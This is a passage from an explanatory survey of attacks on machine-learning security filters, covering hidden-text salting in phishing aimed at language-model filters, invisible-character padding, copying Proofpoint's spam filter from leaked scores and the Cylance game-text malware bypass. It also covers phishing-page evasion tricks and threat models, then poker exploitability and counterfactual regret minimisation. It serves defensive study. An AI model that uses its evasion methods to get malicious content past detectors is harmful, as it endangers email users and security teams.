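Google has since added at least two more models. *Email scams surge over the holiday* (Wen, 2024) describes a large language model that Google trained on phishing, malware and spam. Wen, a senior director at the company, writes that it blocks 20% more spam than before and reviews 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day. Shortly before Black Friday in 2024, Google added a second model to supervise the others. When they flag a risky message, the new model evaluates hundreds of signals and chooses which protections to apply.

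Wen does not mention RETVec, so it is unclear whether Gmail still uses it. The new language model may well read text differently, since Bursztein and colleagues had not found a good method for using RETVec in models that generate text. The 20% figure also has no stated baseline. Gmail already blocked more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware by Google's count, so it can't now be blocking an additional 20% of all spam. Users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the holiday season than a year earlier. That figure is closer to what users experience, but it also depends on how many scams were sent and how readily people reported them.

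Gmail receives so much spam that even a tiny miss rate lets a lot through. Google says that Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute, or about 14 billion a day. If that were 99.9% of the spam it received, about 14 million a day would still get through.

Microsoft has made similar changes. Cohen (2025), in *Microsoft Defender for Office 365's Language AI for Phish*, reports that a language model for phishing had been in use since April 2025 and was blocking a million messages a day with over 99.99% accuracy, but does not say how much phishing it missed. The model works alongside other detectors, and Microsoft describes its classification system as combining large and small language models with other machine-learning models.

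### Hidden text salting

Language models can consider a message's meaning as well as its individual words, but spammers can still feed them text that the recipient never sees, a technique called hidden text salting. Most formatted emails are written in HTML, the language of web pages, with style rules that control how the text looks. A spammer can use these rules to set the font size to zero, make the text transparent or match its colour to the background. A filter that reads the source still processes the hidden words.

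Talos, Cisco's security research group, monitored the technique from March 2024 to July 2025. It found salt in message bodies, headers, attachments and the short preview beside the subject line. One fake PayPal message hid the sentence "Great news, we've got your order". A phishing email in the name of a health insurer had a hidden preview about soup recipes. Another phishing email, written in English, contained hidden French words that misled Microsoft's language detection. Misleading the detection can help a message avoid filters designed for a particular language.

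The salt can also break up telltale words. In a message imitating the security brand Norton LifeLock, the attacker put invisible characters between the letters of the name. Microsoft (2021) had already listed padding with invisible characters and zero-size fonts among common phishing techniques, and Bergholz, Paass and colleagues (2008) had built a system to detect hidden salting.

By 2026, security companies were describing salt aimed at language models. The email security company Barracuda reported in July that it had detected more than a million salted phishing messages since April. The visible text offered gift cards or expiring reward points, while the hidden text contained stories and notes with words such as "puppy", "training" and "book". The senders used hacked websites or look-alike domains with valid email authentication, so the attack targeted checks on the sender as well as on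 the text.

Bertiger and Wescott, of the email security company Sublime Security, described two similar messages in May 2026. One was a fake cloud-storage warning that hid the small print of a real Adidas newsletter, and the other was a health-insurance lure that hid a passage of fiction. They think the attackers hoped detectors would mistake the messages for legitimate newsletters. Sublime caught both, the first because of signs such as urgent language, suspicious links and an unfamiliar sender. The company's language-model analyst also flagged the irrelevant story in the second as an attempt to evade filters.

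These reports show that attackers use the technique, but not how often it works. Barracuda's million messages are those its own products detected, in a campaign it chose to write about. Sublime's two examples are both successes for a product it sells. Neither report would include a message that got past the detector. The attackers' aims are also partly guesswork, since the same hidden story could be meant for an older filter that counts words.

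Talos found some direct evidence that salt can mislead a language model. It gave the HTML source of a phishing email to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and a little hidden text changed the model's reading of the email's intent from "neutral" to "positive". In another example, hidden text changed the sentiment from "Request Action" to "Schedule Meeting". These are single demonstrations with a small model that received the whole source, including text that the recipient would not see. They are weak evidence of how salt would affect a filter that removes hidden text or combines the model with other detectors. Salting differs from the better-known kind of prompt injection, covered in a later section, which gives a model instructions to obey. Bertiger and Wescott rarely saw such instructions in email attacks.

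### A campaign with invisible characters

The most detailed figures come from a campaign that Microsoft (2026) found while looking for prompt injection. Researchers had shown that attackers could hide instructions to language models in "tag characters", which most programs don't display, so Microsoft searched its customers' mail for these characters. The search matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day.

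The messages offered business loans and contained no hidden instructions. The attacker put an invisible tag character inside words such as "funding", which split the word for any filter that did not remove the character. Volume peaked at 2.37 million messages on 26 February, and heavy use of the trick ended after 15 May.

Microsoft says that defences that didn't depend on noticing the tag characters flagged over 99% of the messages. Those defences included sender and link reputation, authentication checks and machine-learning classifiers. This supports Bursztein's case for combining detectors, although it is again a company's account of its own product. Sender reputation was not reliable by itself, because the attacker sent the mail through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing service.

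The trick also made the messages easier to identify, because tag characters are rare in ordinary mail. Microsoft found only one routine legitimate use, in the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales. Once its search excluded those, the characters were a strong warning sign. But the attacker used them for only about three months of a longer campaign, so a rule based on them alone would have missed the messages sent before and after.

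### Checking what the recipient sees

Salting exploits much the same weakness as the word padding of 2004. Barracuda explains that words like "puppy" reduce the effect of words like "rewards", which is also how a good-word attack gets spam past a naive Bayes filter. The copied Adidas newsletter serves the same purpose as the Reuters articles from which Lowd and Meek took good words, since both are public text that a filter is likely to accept.

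Visible padding can distract readers or make them suspicious, and in Dalvi and colleagues' model the penalty for padding limited the spammer to 20 added words. Hiding the padding avoids most of this problem and leaves the sales pitch untouched, so a spammer can add hundreds of words. Barracuda gives the example of a 20-word lure inside a 400-word invisible story, and notes that AI can write a different story for every message. A defender who retrains a filter on padding from old attacks, as Lowd and Meek did, may then find that little of it appears again.

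Concealment, however, leaves evidence that doesn't depend on which words the spammer chose. In *Exploring Content Concealment in Email*, Betts, Biddle and colleagues (2024) looked for it by comparing the text available to a filter with the text a recipient would see. They extracted all the text from each message's HTML, then displayed the message as a mail program would and used optical character recognition (OCR) to read the visible text. Words that appear only in the HTML text are probably hidden. They prepared 1.2 million spam messages from 2003 to 2018 for this comparison, excluding those that relied on images stored elsewhere, which might have changed since.

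A defender can discard the hidden words before classifying the message. Unlike Jorgensen and colleagues' filter that ignored good words, a filter that discards only invisible text keeps everything the recipient can read. Microsoft similarly advises defenders to "normalize before you match", meaning that a filter should remove invisible characters before it looks for suspicious words.

*VBSF* (Hossary and Tomasin, 2025) tested a filter that works entirely from an image of the message. Reading the text by OCR raised the accuracy of naive Bayes from 94% to 96% and of a support vector machine from 80% to 96%. Combining two text classifiers with one that classified the message by its appearance gave 98.3% accuracy. The collection contained only 7,809 messages, mostly from old public sources, and the researchers had added spam tricks to a few by hand.

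The remaining errors were mostly false positives, which made up 1.2% of test messages. If about half of the test messages were legitimate, as in the full collection, the filter blocked roughly 2.3% of legitimate mail. Google tested RETVec at a false positive rate of 0.80%, so this filter would need a stricter threshold before a large service could use it. It would then catch less spam.

Treating hidden content itself as a sign of spam is riskier. Talos searched about a month of mail that customers had reclassified, and found common hiding techniques much more often in spam than in legitimate messages. But legitimate senders also hide tracking images, and some include several layouts for phones and large screens. A filter that blocked every message with hidden content would lose much of this mail.

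Reading an image of every message also takes more computing than reading its source. Taylor and colleagues listed converting images to text among the steps in a filter that need the most computing, and Betts and colleagues note that OCR was still computationally demanding in 2010. Microsoft's mail filter now includes OCR. Spammers can attack the OCR too, as they did in the 2000s by adding noise to image spam, but they have to keep the message readable to people. If they instead make the hidden padding visible so that the OCR reads it, the recipient sees it too.

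## Attacks on commercial security products and what security teams have adopted

Google decided not to put its filter's scores in message headers, because spammers could have learned from them. Proofpoint, which filters mail for other organisations, did put scores there, and in 2019 two researchers used them to train a copy of one of its spam filters. Positive Technologies' *PT-2020-10610* (2020) credits the finding to Nick Landers and one other person. According to NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, an attacker could learn from the copy how to write mail that gets better scores.

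An attacker could get the scores without having an account behind the filter. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains that if a message was addressed to someone who didn't exist, the customer's mail server might bounce it back to the sender with the score still in the headers. Graham-Cumming had wanted defenders to withhold bounce messages, among other kinds of feedback.

In model extraction, the attacker trains a copy of the filter on the scores collected from it, then tests wordings on the copy before sending them to the real filter. Scores make this much easier than verdicts do. A verdict of spam or legitimate carries at most one bit, while a score on a thousand-step scale can carry almost ten. Lowd and Meek's attackers saw only verdicts, which is partly why they needed thousands of test messages.

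The idea of copying a spam filter was at least 15 years old. In 2004 Graham-Cumming trained a second filter on the words that got spam past his first one, and in 2005 Lowd and Meek's frequency-ratio attack approximated a filter's weights from public text. In 2018 Bursztein listed copying spam filters among the known types of attack. Landers and his co-author contributed a demonstration on a commercial product that was leaking its scores.

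It is unclear whether they started from the earlier research. OpenCVE's *CVE-2019-20634* links to their code and to slides from DerbyCon, a 2019 security conference, but the vulnerability records cite no academic work. The records also give no success rate, so they don't show how much spam the copy would have helped deliver.

Proofpoint rated the risk as low, at 3.7 out of 10. It replied that it updated its spam rules every five minutes, that customers who followed its advice would not send the bounce messages, and that the great majority also used a newer engine. That engine updates its model in real time and separately for each recipient, which makes it hard to copy. Graham had made a similar argument, that good words differ from person to person. The score in the headers was also an interim value that the product didn't use directly to block spam.

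These are reasonable points about how much damage the copy could do, but Proofpoint did not dispute that outsiders could build one. Frequent rule updates make a copy less accurate only if they also change the engine it imitates, and Proofpoint did not claim that they did. It recommended that customers reject mail to non-existent recipients. It presented removing the scores from the headers only as an optional step, although it said that removing them would not make the filter less effective.

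### Video-game text and Cylance's malware scanner

Cylance, which BlackBerry had just bought for $1.4 billion, sold an antivirus product called PROTECT that used a neural network to judge whether a program file was malicious. On 18 July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber, a small Sydney company, published *Cylance, I Kill You!*, which describes how to make PROTECT accept almost any malware by adding text from a video game to the end of the malicious file.

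PROTECT leaked even more information than Proofpoint's filter. Its log recorded a score for each file, from −1,000 for the most malicious to +1,000 for the most benign. The model was also on every customer's computer, where the researchers could study it and score as many files as they liked without Cylance noticing. This comes close to the perfect knowledge that Lowd and Meek had called unrealistic, but which is realistic for any product that runs on the attacker's own machine.

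The model turned each file into about 7,000 numbers. Some depended on the file's structure, which is laborious to change without breaking the program. Many others depended on strings, the pieces of text inside a file. Anyone can add text to the end of a program without affecting what it does, so an attacker had to work out which text to add.

Ashkenazy and Zini found a separate mechanism that overrode the model for a few dozen families of programs. Cylance had probably added it to correct mistakes such as false positives. One of the families was a popular online game, and they guessed that the main model had also learned to treat text from that game as a sign that a file was safe. When they added the game's text to Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, its score rose from −852 to 999.

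This is a good-word attack in which the malicious code takes the place of the sales pitch and the game supplies the good words. Padding has less of a downside here than in email, because nobody reads the text inside a program file. The researchers first added about 5 megabytes of text, then cut this to 60 kilobytes by keeping only the strings that the model recognised. The model's flaw resembles that of Lowd and Meek's maximum-entropy filter, which relied too heavily on a few good words.

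Skylight Cyber reported that the method worked on all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and on nearly 90% of a larger sample of 384. Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) gives about 84% for the larger sample. In that sample, the average score rose from −0.92 to 0.63 on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers also ran modified malware on computers protected by PROTECT, and nothing else in the product stopped it.

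Cylance's own tests found that the bypass worked 50% of the time, according to *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. CERT/CC thought the difference hardly mattered, because an attacker would need little effort either way. At 50%, an attacker with five different malicious programs would have a 97% chance of getting at least one through, if the outcomes were independent.

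Ashkenazy and Zini did not warn Cylance before publishing, because they did not consider the problem a software vulnerability. Cylance responded within three days. According to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, the company added controls to detect tampering with a file's features, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It also rejected the word "universal" and said, in a statement quoted in SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution*, that the technique bypassed one component "in certain circumstances".

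Cylance told CERT/CC that it had fully fixed the problem. CERT/CC expected the patch to stop the published strings and make similar attacks harder to find, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for tampering. In September, Skylight Cyber wrote that the method still worked on Cylance's home edition and that it had been unable to check the business edition.

The earlier research gives some support to CERT/CC's doubts. Lowd and Meek's penalty on large weights made their filter only somewhat harder to attack. Removing features also has a drawback, as Jorgensen and colleagues found with their filter that ignored good words. Ashkenazy made a similar point to Vice. The bias towards games existed because Cylance had been getting false positives on games, so it would be hard to remove without bringing some of them back.

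Lowd and Meek had hoped that defenders could retrain faster than attackers could find new good words. Cylance's chief scientist, Ryan Permeh, acknowledged that the company might have overestimated the "goodness" of some features. He expected retraining to be quick, but Cylance retrained its models only about every six months, and its marketing presented infrequent updates as an advantage. Ashkenazy and Zini's whole project took about a week, including writing the blog post.

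They seem to have rediscovered the good-word attack without knowing the research. They traced the idea to the product's code and its list of exceptions, and wrote that "we are not AI experts, heck, we're not even power users". Ashkenazy told Vice that, as far as he knew, theirs was a world-first attack on a security company's machine learning. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) mentions an earlier attack on a deployed security filter, in which Liang and colleagues cracked Google's filter for phishing pages in 2016.

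CERT/CC described the flaw as an instance of a common weakness in machine learning and referred readers to an academic survey. It advised developers to test their products with three public toolkits for generating attacks, and to keep using signatures and other traditional methods alongside machine learning. CISA's *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019), a US government alert, passed on the warning the next day.

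### Phishing pages that confused a commercial detector

Researchers carried out both of these attacks, which show what an attacker could do, but the published accounts mention no criminals who did the same. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for attacks in the records of a working product to find out what attackers actually do. Four of the six authors worked in industry: two at Norton, one at Meta and one at Robust Intelligence, a company that sells security for AI systems.

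They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They then turned to a security company whose detector looks for phishing pages, fake websites that imitate a known brand to steal passwords. The detector combines several image classifiers, which compare a page's logo, appearance and login form with those of real brands. It passes pages it is uncertain about to a human analyst.

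In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages. It was uncertain about 9,174 of those that imitated the 40 most targeted web domains. Two of the paper's authors independently reviewed screenshots of these pages, looking for any that might have been altered to fool a classifier, and met to settle disagreements. They stopped when they had found 100, after looking at about 4,600. The detector was uncertain about the other 4,500 or so because they looked unlike anything in its training data, for example when a brand had a new logo.

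The 100 suspicious pages used these tricks:

| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in an altered style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several overlapping or repeated forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages used more than one trick. None of the tricks requires mathematics. Blurring and stretching make the company's name harder for software to read, as spammers' noise did in the image spam of the 2000s. Removing the logo leaves a logo classifier with nothing to compare. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that the attackers had probably not used gradients, which most academic attacks rely on.

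The study is good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that attackers use nothing else. It included only pages that the detector was uncertain about. If an attacker had used gradients to make the detector confident that a phishing page was harmless, that page would never have reached an analyst or entered the sample. The study also covers only one company in one month, and a screenshot doesn't reveal how the attacker made the page. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged this last problem on a poster for a 2023 conference, where they wrote that perhaps real attackers do compute gradients, but that nobody can prove it yet.

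Phishing pages also have to fool people. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 participants pages that had got past the automatic threshold of a similar commercial detector, without saying that the study was about phishing. Participants easily recognised some as phishing, but a few well-made pages deceived nearly everyone, including IT experts. The researchers note that most of the pages the company gave them were poorly made. An attacker faces the same trade-off as a spammer who adds visible padding, because a change that confuses the detector may also make the victim suspicious.

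### Measuring the cost of an attack

Lowd and Meek measured the cost of an attack in test messages, and many later papers also count queries. Apruzzese and colleagues question this measure with data from a 2021 contest, in which teams altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. The contestants could see each detector's score but not how it worked. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors:

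| Final rank | Queries |
|---|---|
| 1 | 320 |
| 2 | 343 |
| 3 | 608 |
| 4 | 9,982 |

The winners, two scientists from Kaspersky, had planned to copy the detectors, as Landers and his co-author had copied Proofpoint's filter. They dropped the idea because it would have taken too many queries, and the contest ranked tied teams by how few queries they had used. Instead they relied on their detailed knowledge of how web pages work, and made their last submission after 42 days. One person working alone came third in 12 days. The fourth team probably automated most of its work.

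The winners' attack used the fewest queries, but it may have taken the most working time. The difference in time is hard to quantify because the winners spent part of the 42 days waiting to see how their rivals did. A real attacker might well prefer the fourth team's method, unless the defender limits queries.

Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, that the four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. According to slides they presented in 2023, only three of the 88 papers gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort.

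### What practitioners say

Surveys suggest that most companies have given these attacks little attention. Apruzzese and colleagues summarise several:

- Kumar and colleagues (2020) surveyed 28 companies. Most did not know how to respond to attacks on machine learning, and poisoning worried them most.
- Boenisch and colleagues (2021) found that many developers had never thought about securing their models.
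- Bieringer and colleagues (2022) interviewed developers and concluded that most did not understand enough to secure a system in use, although a third felt insecure about such attacks.
- Grosse and colleagues (2022) asked hundreds of practitioners about defences. The general reaction was "Why do so?"

Companies that said they don't know how to defend themselves may be neglecting a real danger, but those that said they see no reason to may have judged correctly that other dangers are greater. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, took the second view in 2022, arguing that many attacks of more common kinds already got past detectors, so it made little sense to give this kind priority. In his view, building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving an obvious mark that defenders can search for takes more resources than calculating how to fool a model.

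The Cylance attack illustrates his point. Once the game's strings were public, a defender could search for them in any file, and attackers would have needed a new source of good text. But the researchers found the first source within a week, which shows the limit of the argument.

In *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse and colleagues compared the six most studied kinds of attack with survey answers from 271 practitioners. They found that each kind could occur in practice, but that researchers often assumed attackers had more information than real ones would. All of these surveys are at least three years old, so they show little about how companies that now use language models see the risk.

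### The ATLAS catalogue and the NIST taxonomy

The research has entered security practice through two reference works. One is ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. It follows the format of MITRE's older ATT&CK catalogue, which many security teams use to describe ordinary hacking. Each entry belongs to a stage of an attack, such as gathering information or gaining access, and case studies show how the stages fit together.

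ATLAS took its main attack types from academic research, including evasion, poisoning and training a copy of the model, and added the steps that come before them. PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection*, which reproduces the ATLAS entry on Cylance, divides the attack into six steps, starting with reconnaissance, gaining access to the model and discovering how it works. Academic papers often assume that the attacker has already completed these first steps, but they took up much of Skylight Cyber's effort, and a defender could have made the attack harder there. ATLAS labels the case an exercise to distinguish it from attacks by criminals. Another database, AVID (2023), classes it as an adversarial example, the term image researchers use for an input altered to fool a model.

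NIST, the US standards institute, publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, most recently in 2025. Much of it follows the framework that Barreno, Huang and their colleagues at Berkeley developed between 2006 and 2011. The taxonomy separates poisoning from evasion, as the framework's influence axis did, and groups attackers' goals under availability, integrity and privacy, the framework's three kinds of violation. It also classifies attackers by what they know and can control.

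NIST's main additions concern generative AI. It added a fourth attacker goal, misuse, which means getting a model to produce something its developer meant to prevent. It also covers indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material the model will read.

Neither work is a standard that companies must meet, and their existence doesn't show how many security teams act on them. But they give researchers and practitioners common terms, which both groups needed. Apruzzese and colleagues found that papers used "black-box", a standard term for an attacker with little or no knowledge of a system, to mean quite different things. In some papers, the attacker had the same training data as the defender.

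### Do academic threat models miss real attackers?

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Critics say academic threat models describe the wrong attacker and target. Of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, 89% considered only deep learning and 63% tested attacks on images. Only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusions, and only 20% experimented on a real system.

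In a typical paper, the attacker also faces a single classifier and sees its output. At Facebook, the classifier that examines a post's content is the last of four layers of defence against spam. The first three check for automated activity, for fake or stolen accounts, and for behaviour unlike an ordinary user's. Spammers who get blocked usually can't tell which layer caught them, so they can't run a search like Lowd and Meek's, in which every result came from the same filter.

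Real attackers may also prevent the classifier from seeing the harmful content. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied messages that had passed every layer of protection at five companies and that employees then reported over ten months. The researchers had to build special software to get past the attackers' cloaking, which shows a security scanner a harmless page and the victim the phishing page. A classifier trained to withstand altered images would not help against cloaking.

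*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same criticism. It argues that gradient attacks are impractical against network intrusion detection systems because outsiders can't see inside these systems or query them, and can't change one property of network traffic without affecting others. Defences against gradient attacks would therefore take a lot of resources and achieve little. However, the paper relies on Apruzzese for its statement that no known intruder has used gradients, so it adds no new evidence about what attackers do.

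Many researchers argue that a defender shouldn't depend on the attacker's ignorance. The events of 2019 support them, because Cylance and Proofpoint both exposed information that earlier research had shown to be useful to attackers. Attackers can also exploit a weakness without using the method researchers used to find it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tests a gradient-based attack and also considers an attacker who can't compute gradients. Such an attacker could make random changes and keep the best ones, although this would presumably take more attempts.

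The critics and the researchers disagree less than they appear to. The critics are mostly right about methods, since the attacks seen in use take little effort and depend on knowledge of email, web pages or program files. But the researchers have mostly identified the right weaknesses, because hidden stories in phishing mail and game text in malware both exploit a model that lets benign features outweigh malicious ones. The spam research of 2004 and 2005 anticipated these attacks better than most of the later work on images, probably because it assumed an attacker who wanted to sell something and considered what that attacker would give up with each change.

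How defenders should spend their money remains in dispute. Apruzzese and colleagues propose that they weigh an attack's likelihood and damage against the cost of stopping it, which favours layered detection over training a model to withstand the worst case. The vendors' responses in 2019 fit this advice. Proofpoint relied mainly on its other detectors and frequent updates. Cylance changed its model, but neither company announced plans to train on simulated attacks, the approach Dalvi and colleagues had proposed in 2004. But defenders can estimate likelihood only from what they can observe, and an attack that works well may leave no record. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore call for forensic methods that could determine from a malicious file or page whether its maker had used gradients.

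## Poker programs and the measurement of exploitability

A poker match, like a record of past attacks, reveals only the weaknesses that opponents happened to exploit. But poker has fixed rules, so in a two-player game it is possible in principle to calculate how much the best possible opponent would win against a program.

Most of this research concerns heads-up (two-player) Texas hold'em. Each player holds two private cards, and five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting. Before each hand, one player puts in a forced bet, the big blind, and the other puts in half as much. Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. A player who always folds loses 1,000 mbb when posting the big blind and 500 when posting the smaller bet, an average of 750 per hand. A strong professional aims to win at least 50 mbb per hand.

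From 2006, research groups entered their programs in the Annual Computer Poker Competition. For years nobody could calculate how exploitable the entries were, even for limit hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed. Limit hold'em has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ game states, and visiting each one would take ten years at three billion states per second. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) introduced a faster method, which steps through the public events (the bets and shared cards) and evaluates all the private hands together at each step. With further optimizations, computing a best response took 76 processor-days, or about a day on 72 processors.

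They measured seven programs from the 2010 competition, including Rockhopper, the top-ranked one:

| Program | Result against Rockhopper (mbb) | Exploitability (mbb) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

Rockhopper barely beat the two Hyperborean programs but was more than twice as exploitable. PULPO was more exploitable still, but won the event that rewarded total winnings against all the entrants. Match results usefully measure how well a program does against the opponents it meets. Exploitability is the pessimistic measure, and Johanson and colleagues thought it unlikely that an opponent who didn't already know a program's whole strategy could win as much as its exploitability figure indicates.

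### Counterfactual regret minimisation

The most successful programs computed their strategies by counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a form of self-play that dates from 2007. After each round, CFR calculates a regret for every option at every decision point. An option's regret is how much more the player would have won by always choosing it at that point than by playing as it did. In the next round, the player follows a rule called regret matching, choosing each option with probability proportional to its total regret so far and ignoring options whose total is negative.

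A simple poker game shows how exploitability is measured. Each player puts in one chip. Player 1 gets an ace or a queen with equal probability, and player 2 always has a king. Player 1 can check, in which case the higher card wins, or bet one more chip, in which case player 2 must call or fold. Player 1 always bets with the ace, so the only decisions left are whether player 1 bluffs with the queen and whether player 2 calls a bet.

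In round 1 there are no regrets yet, so both players choose each option half the time. Checking with the queen loses 1 chip. Bluffing wins 1 if player 2 folds and loses 2 if player 2 calls, so it averages −0.5. Player 1's even mix of the two averages −0.75, so the regret is +0.25 for bluffing and −0.25 for checking.

For player 2, CFR weights each possible situation by how likely the cards and player 1's choices are to produce it. It leaves out player 2's own earlier choices, which is why the regret is called counterfactual. Suppose player 1 holds the ace in one deal and the queen in another, and always bets the ace but bets the queen half the time. Folding to these bets loses 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 chips. Calling loses 2 to the ace and wins 2 × 0.5 = 1 from the queen, so it loses 1 overall. An equal mixture of folding and calling loses 1.25, so calling has a regret of +0.25 and folding −0.25.

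| Round | Player 1 bluffs | Player 2 calls | Total regret: bluff, check | Total regret: call, fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | +0.25, −0.25 | +0.25, −0.25 |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | +0.25, +0.75 | +0.25, −2.25 |
| 3 | 25% | 100% | −0.50, +1.00 | +0.25, −2.00 |

In round 2, only bluffing and calling have positive regret, so the players always choose them. Every bluff now loses 2 chips, but checking would have lost only 1, so the regret for checking rises by 1. In round 3, player 1 therefore bluffs 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75) = 25% of the time.

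The strategies keep swinging like this, and player 1 never bluffs from round 4 to round 9. However, the averages over all the rounds eventually approach the equilibrium, which is to bluff a third of the time and call two thirds of the time. After three rounds, the averages are 58% bluffing and 83% calling.

The convergence guarantee relies on the fact that, in a two-player zero-sum game, the exploitabilities of the two average strategies add up to at most the players' combined average regret. In the example, the highest regret totals after three rounds are 1.00 and 0.25, and their sum divided by three is 0.42 chips per pair of deals. Always calling is a best response to the average bluffer and gains 0.25 over equilibrium play. Never bluffing is a best response to the average caller and gains 0.17, so the two gains also add up to 0.42. Total regret grows no faster than the square root of the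 number of rounds, so four times as many rounds halve the bound.

The guarantee applies to the average strategy, and only in the game that CFR solved. The competition programs solved simplified games that grouped similar hands. Johanson and colleagues found that as CFR ran longer, exploitability in the simplified game kept falling, while in the real game it fell at first and then slowly rose. They called this a form of overfitting.

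### The near-solution of limit hold'em

In January 2015, Bowling, Burch and colleagues announced in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* that they had essentially solved the limit game without grouping any hands. Their program, Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb. At a table with a $10 big blind, a perfect opponent would win about one cent per hand from it on average.

Here, a game is "essentially solved" if a known strategy would have at least a 1-in-20 chance of being ahead, by luck, after a lifetime of play against an opponent who always makes the best response. A lifetime means 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. A strategy with an exploitability below about 1 mbb meets this standard.

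Bowling's group used CFR+, a variant that resets negative regret totals to zero. In the tiny game under ordinary CFR, player 1 doesn't bluff until round 10, although player 2 calls only 20% of the time in round 7 and never in round 8, because the regret total for bluffing had fallen to −3.5 and first had to rise above zero. CFR+ starts using an option again as soon as it does well, however badly it did before. The group's computation took 68.5 days on 200 computers and needed about 11 terabytes of storage.

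Researchers also used Cepheus as a near-perfect opponent to test older programs. Many highly exploitable programs lost to it only slowly, because an equilibrium strategy is not designed to exploit its opponent's mistakes. The University of Alberta's 2009 program lost less to Cepheus than its predecessor did, but was more exploitable. Even a match of 100,000 hands has a margin of error of 31 mbb, which is larger than most of these programs' losses.

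### Local best response

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of chips they have. This raises the number of decision points from about 10¹⁴ to more than 10¹⁶⁰, far too many to compute an exact best response. Programs for this game grouped similar hands, allowed only a few bet sizes, and treated any other bet as the most similar of those sizes.

Lisý and Bowling (2016) tested such programs in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, using a simple attack called local best response. The attacker can look up how often the program would take each action with each of its 1,326 possible hands, and uses this to work out how likely each hand is. For example, if the program is equally likely to hold either of two hands, and bets 90% of the time with the first and 30% with the second, then a bet raises the probability of the first hand to 75%. The attacker then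 calculates the expected winnings from each bet it could make, assuming that nobody bets again, and chooses the best.

That assumption is often wrong, so the attacker misses opportunities. But it plays legal poker, and by definition no legal strategy can win more on average than a true best response. Its winnings are therefore a lower bound on the program's exploitability. The highest bounds were:

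| Program | Exploitability (mbb) |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | at least 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | at least 4,789 |
| Slumbot 2016 | at least 4,020 |
| Act1 2016 | at least 3,302 |
| Always folding | 750 |

Even allowing for sampling error, each program would lose over four times as much to the opponent best able to exploit it as a player who folds every hand would lose. Slumbot and Act1 had come second and third in the 2016 competition, where the margin in each match among the top three was less than 24 mbb. Slumbot had beaten Act1, but the attack won more from Slumbot than from Act1. The test did not include the competition's winner, Baby Tartanian8.

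Another program in the study shows how misleading a lower bound can be. It distinguished every hand but was built with only a few bet sizes. An attacker limited to those sizes lost 536 mbb, although a true best response would have won 90. The same attacker won 2,403 mbb when it could choose from 56 bet sizes.

Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) avoided much of this problem in *DeepStack*, which solves each situation as it arises and so never has to round an opponent's bet. They proved that its exploitability stays below k₁ε + k₂/√T, where ε is the error in its estimates of how later play will turn out, T is the number of CFR rounds, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. But to decide within seconds, the working program considers only a few bets for itself and its opponent, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

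### Libratus, a defender that repaired itself overnight

In January 2017, the program Libratus played 120,000 hands of no-limit hold'em against four leading professionals over 20 days. The professionals split $200,000, most of it according to how well each did compared with the worst of them, so they had good reason to look for the program's weaknesses. Brown and Sandholm, who built Libratus, report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that it won by 147 mbb (thousandths of a big blind) per hand and beat each professional individually. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* puts its final lead at $1,766,250 in chips.

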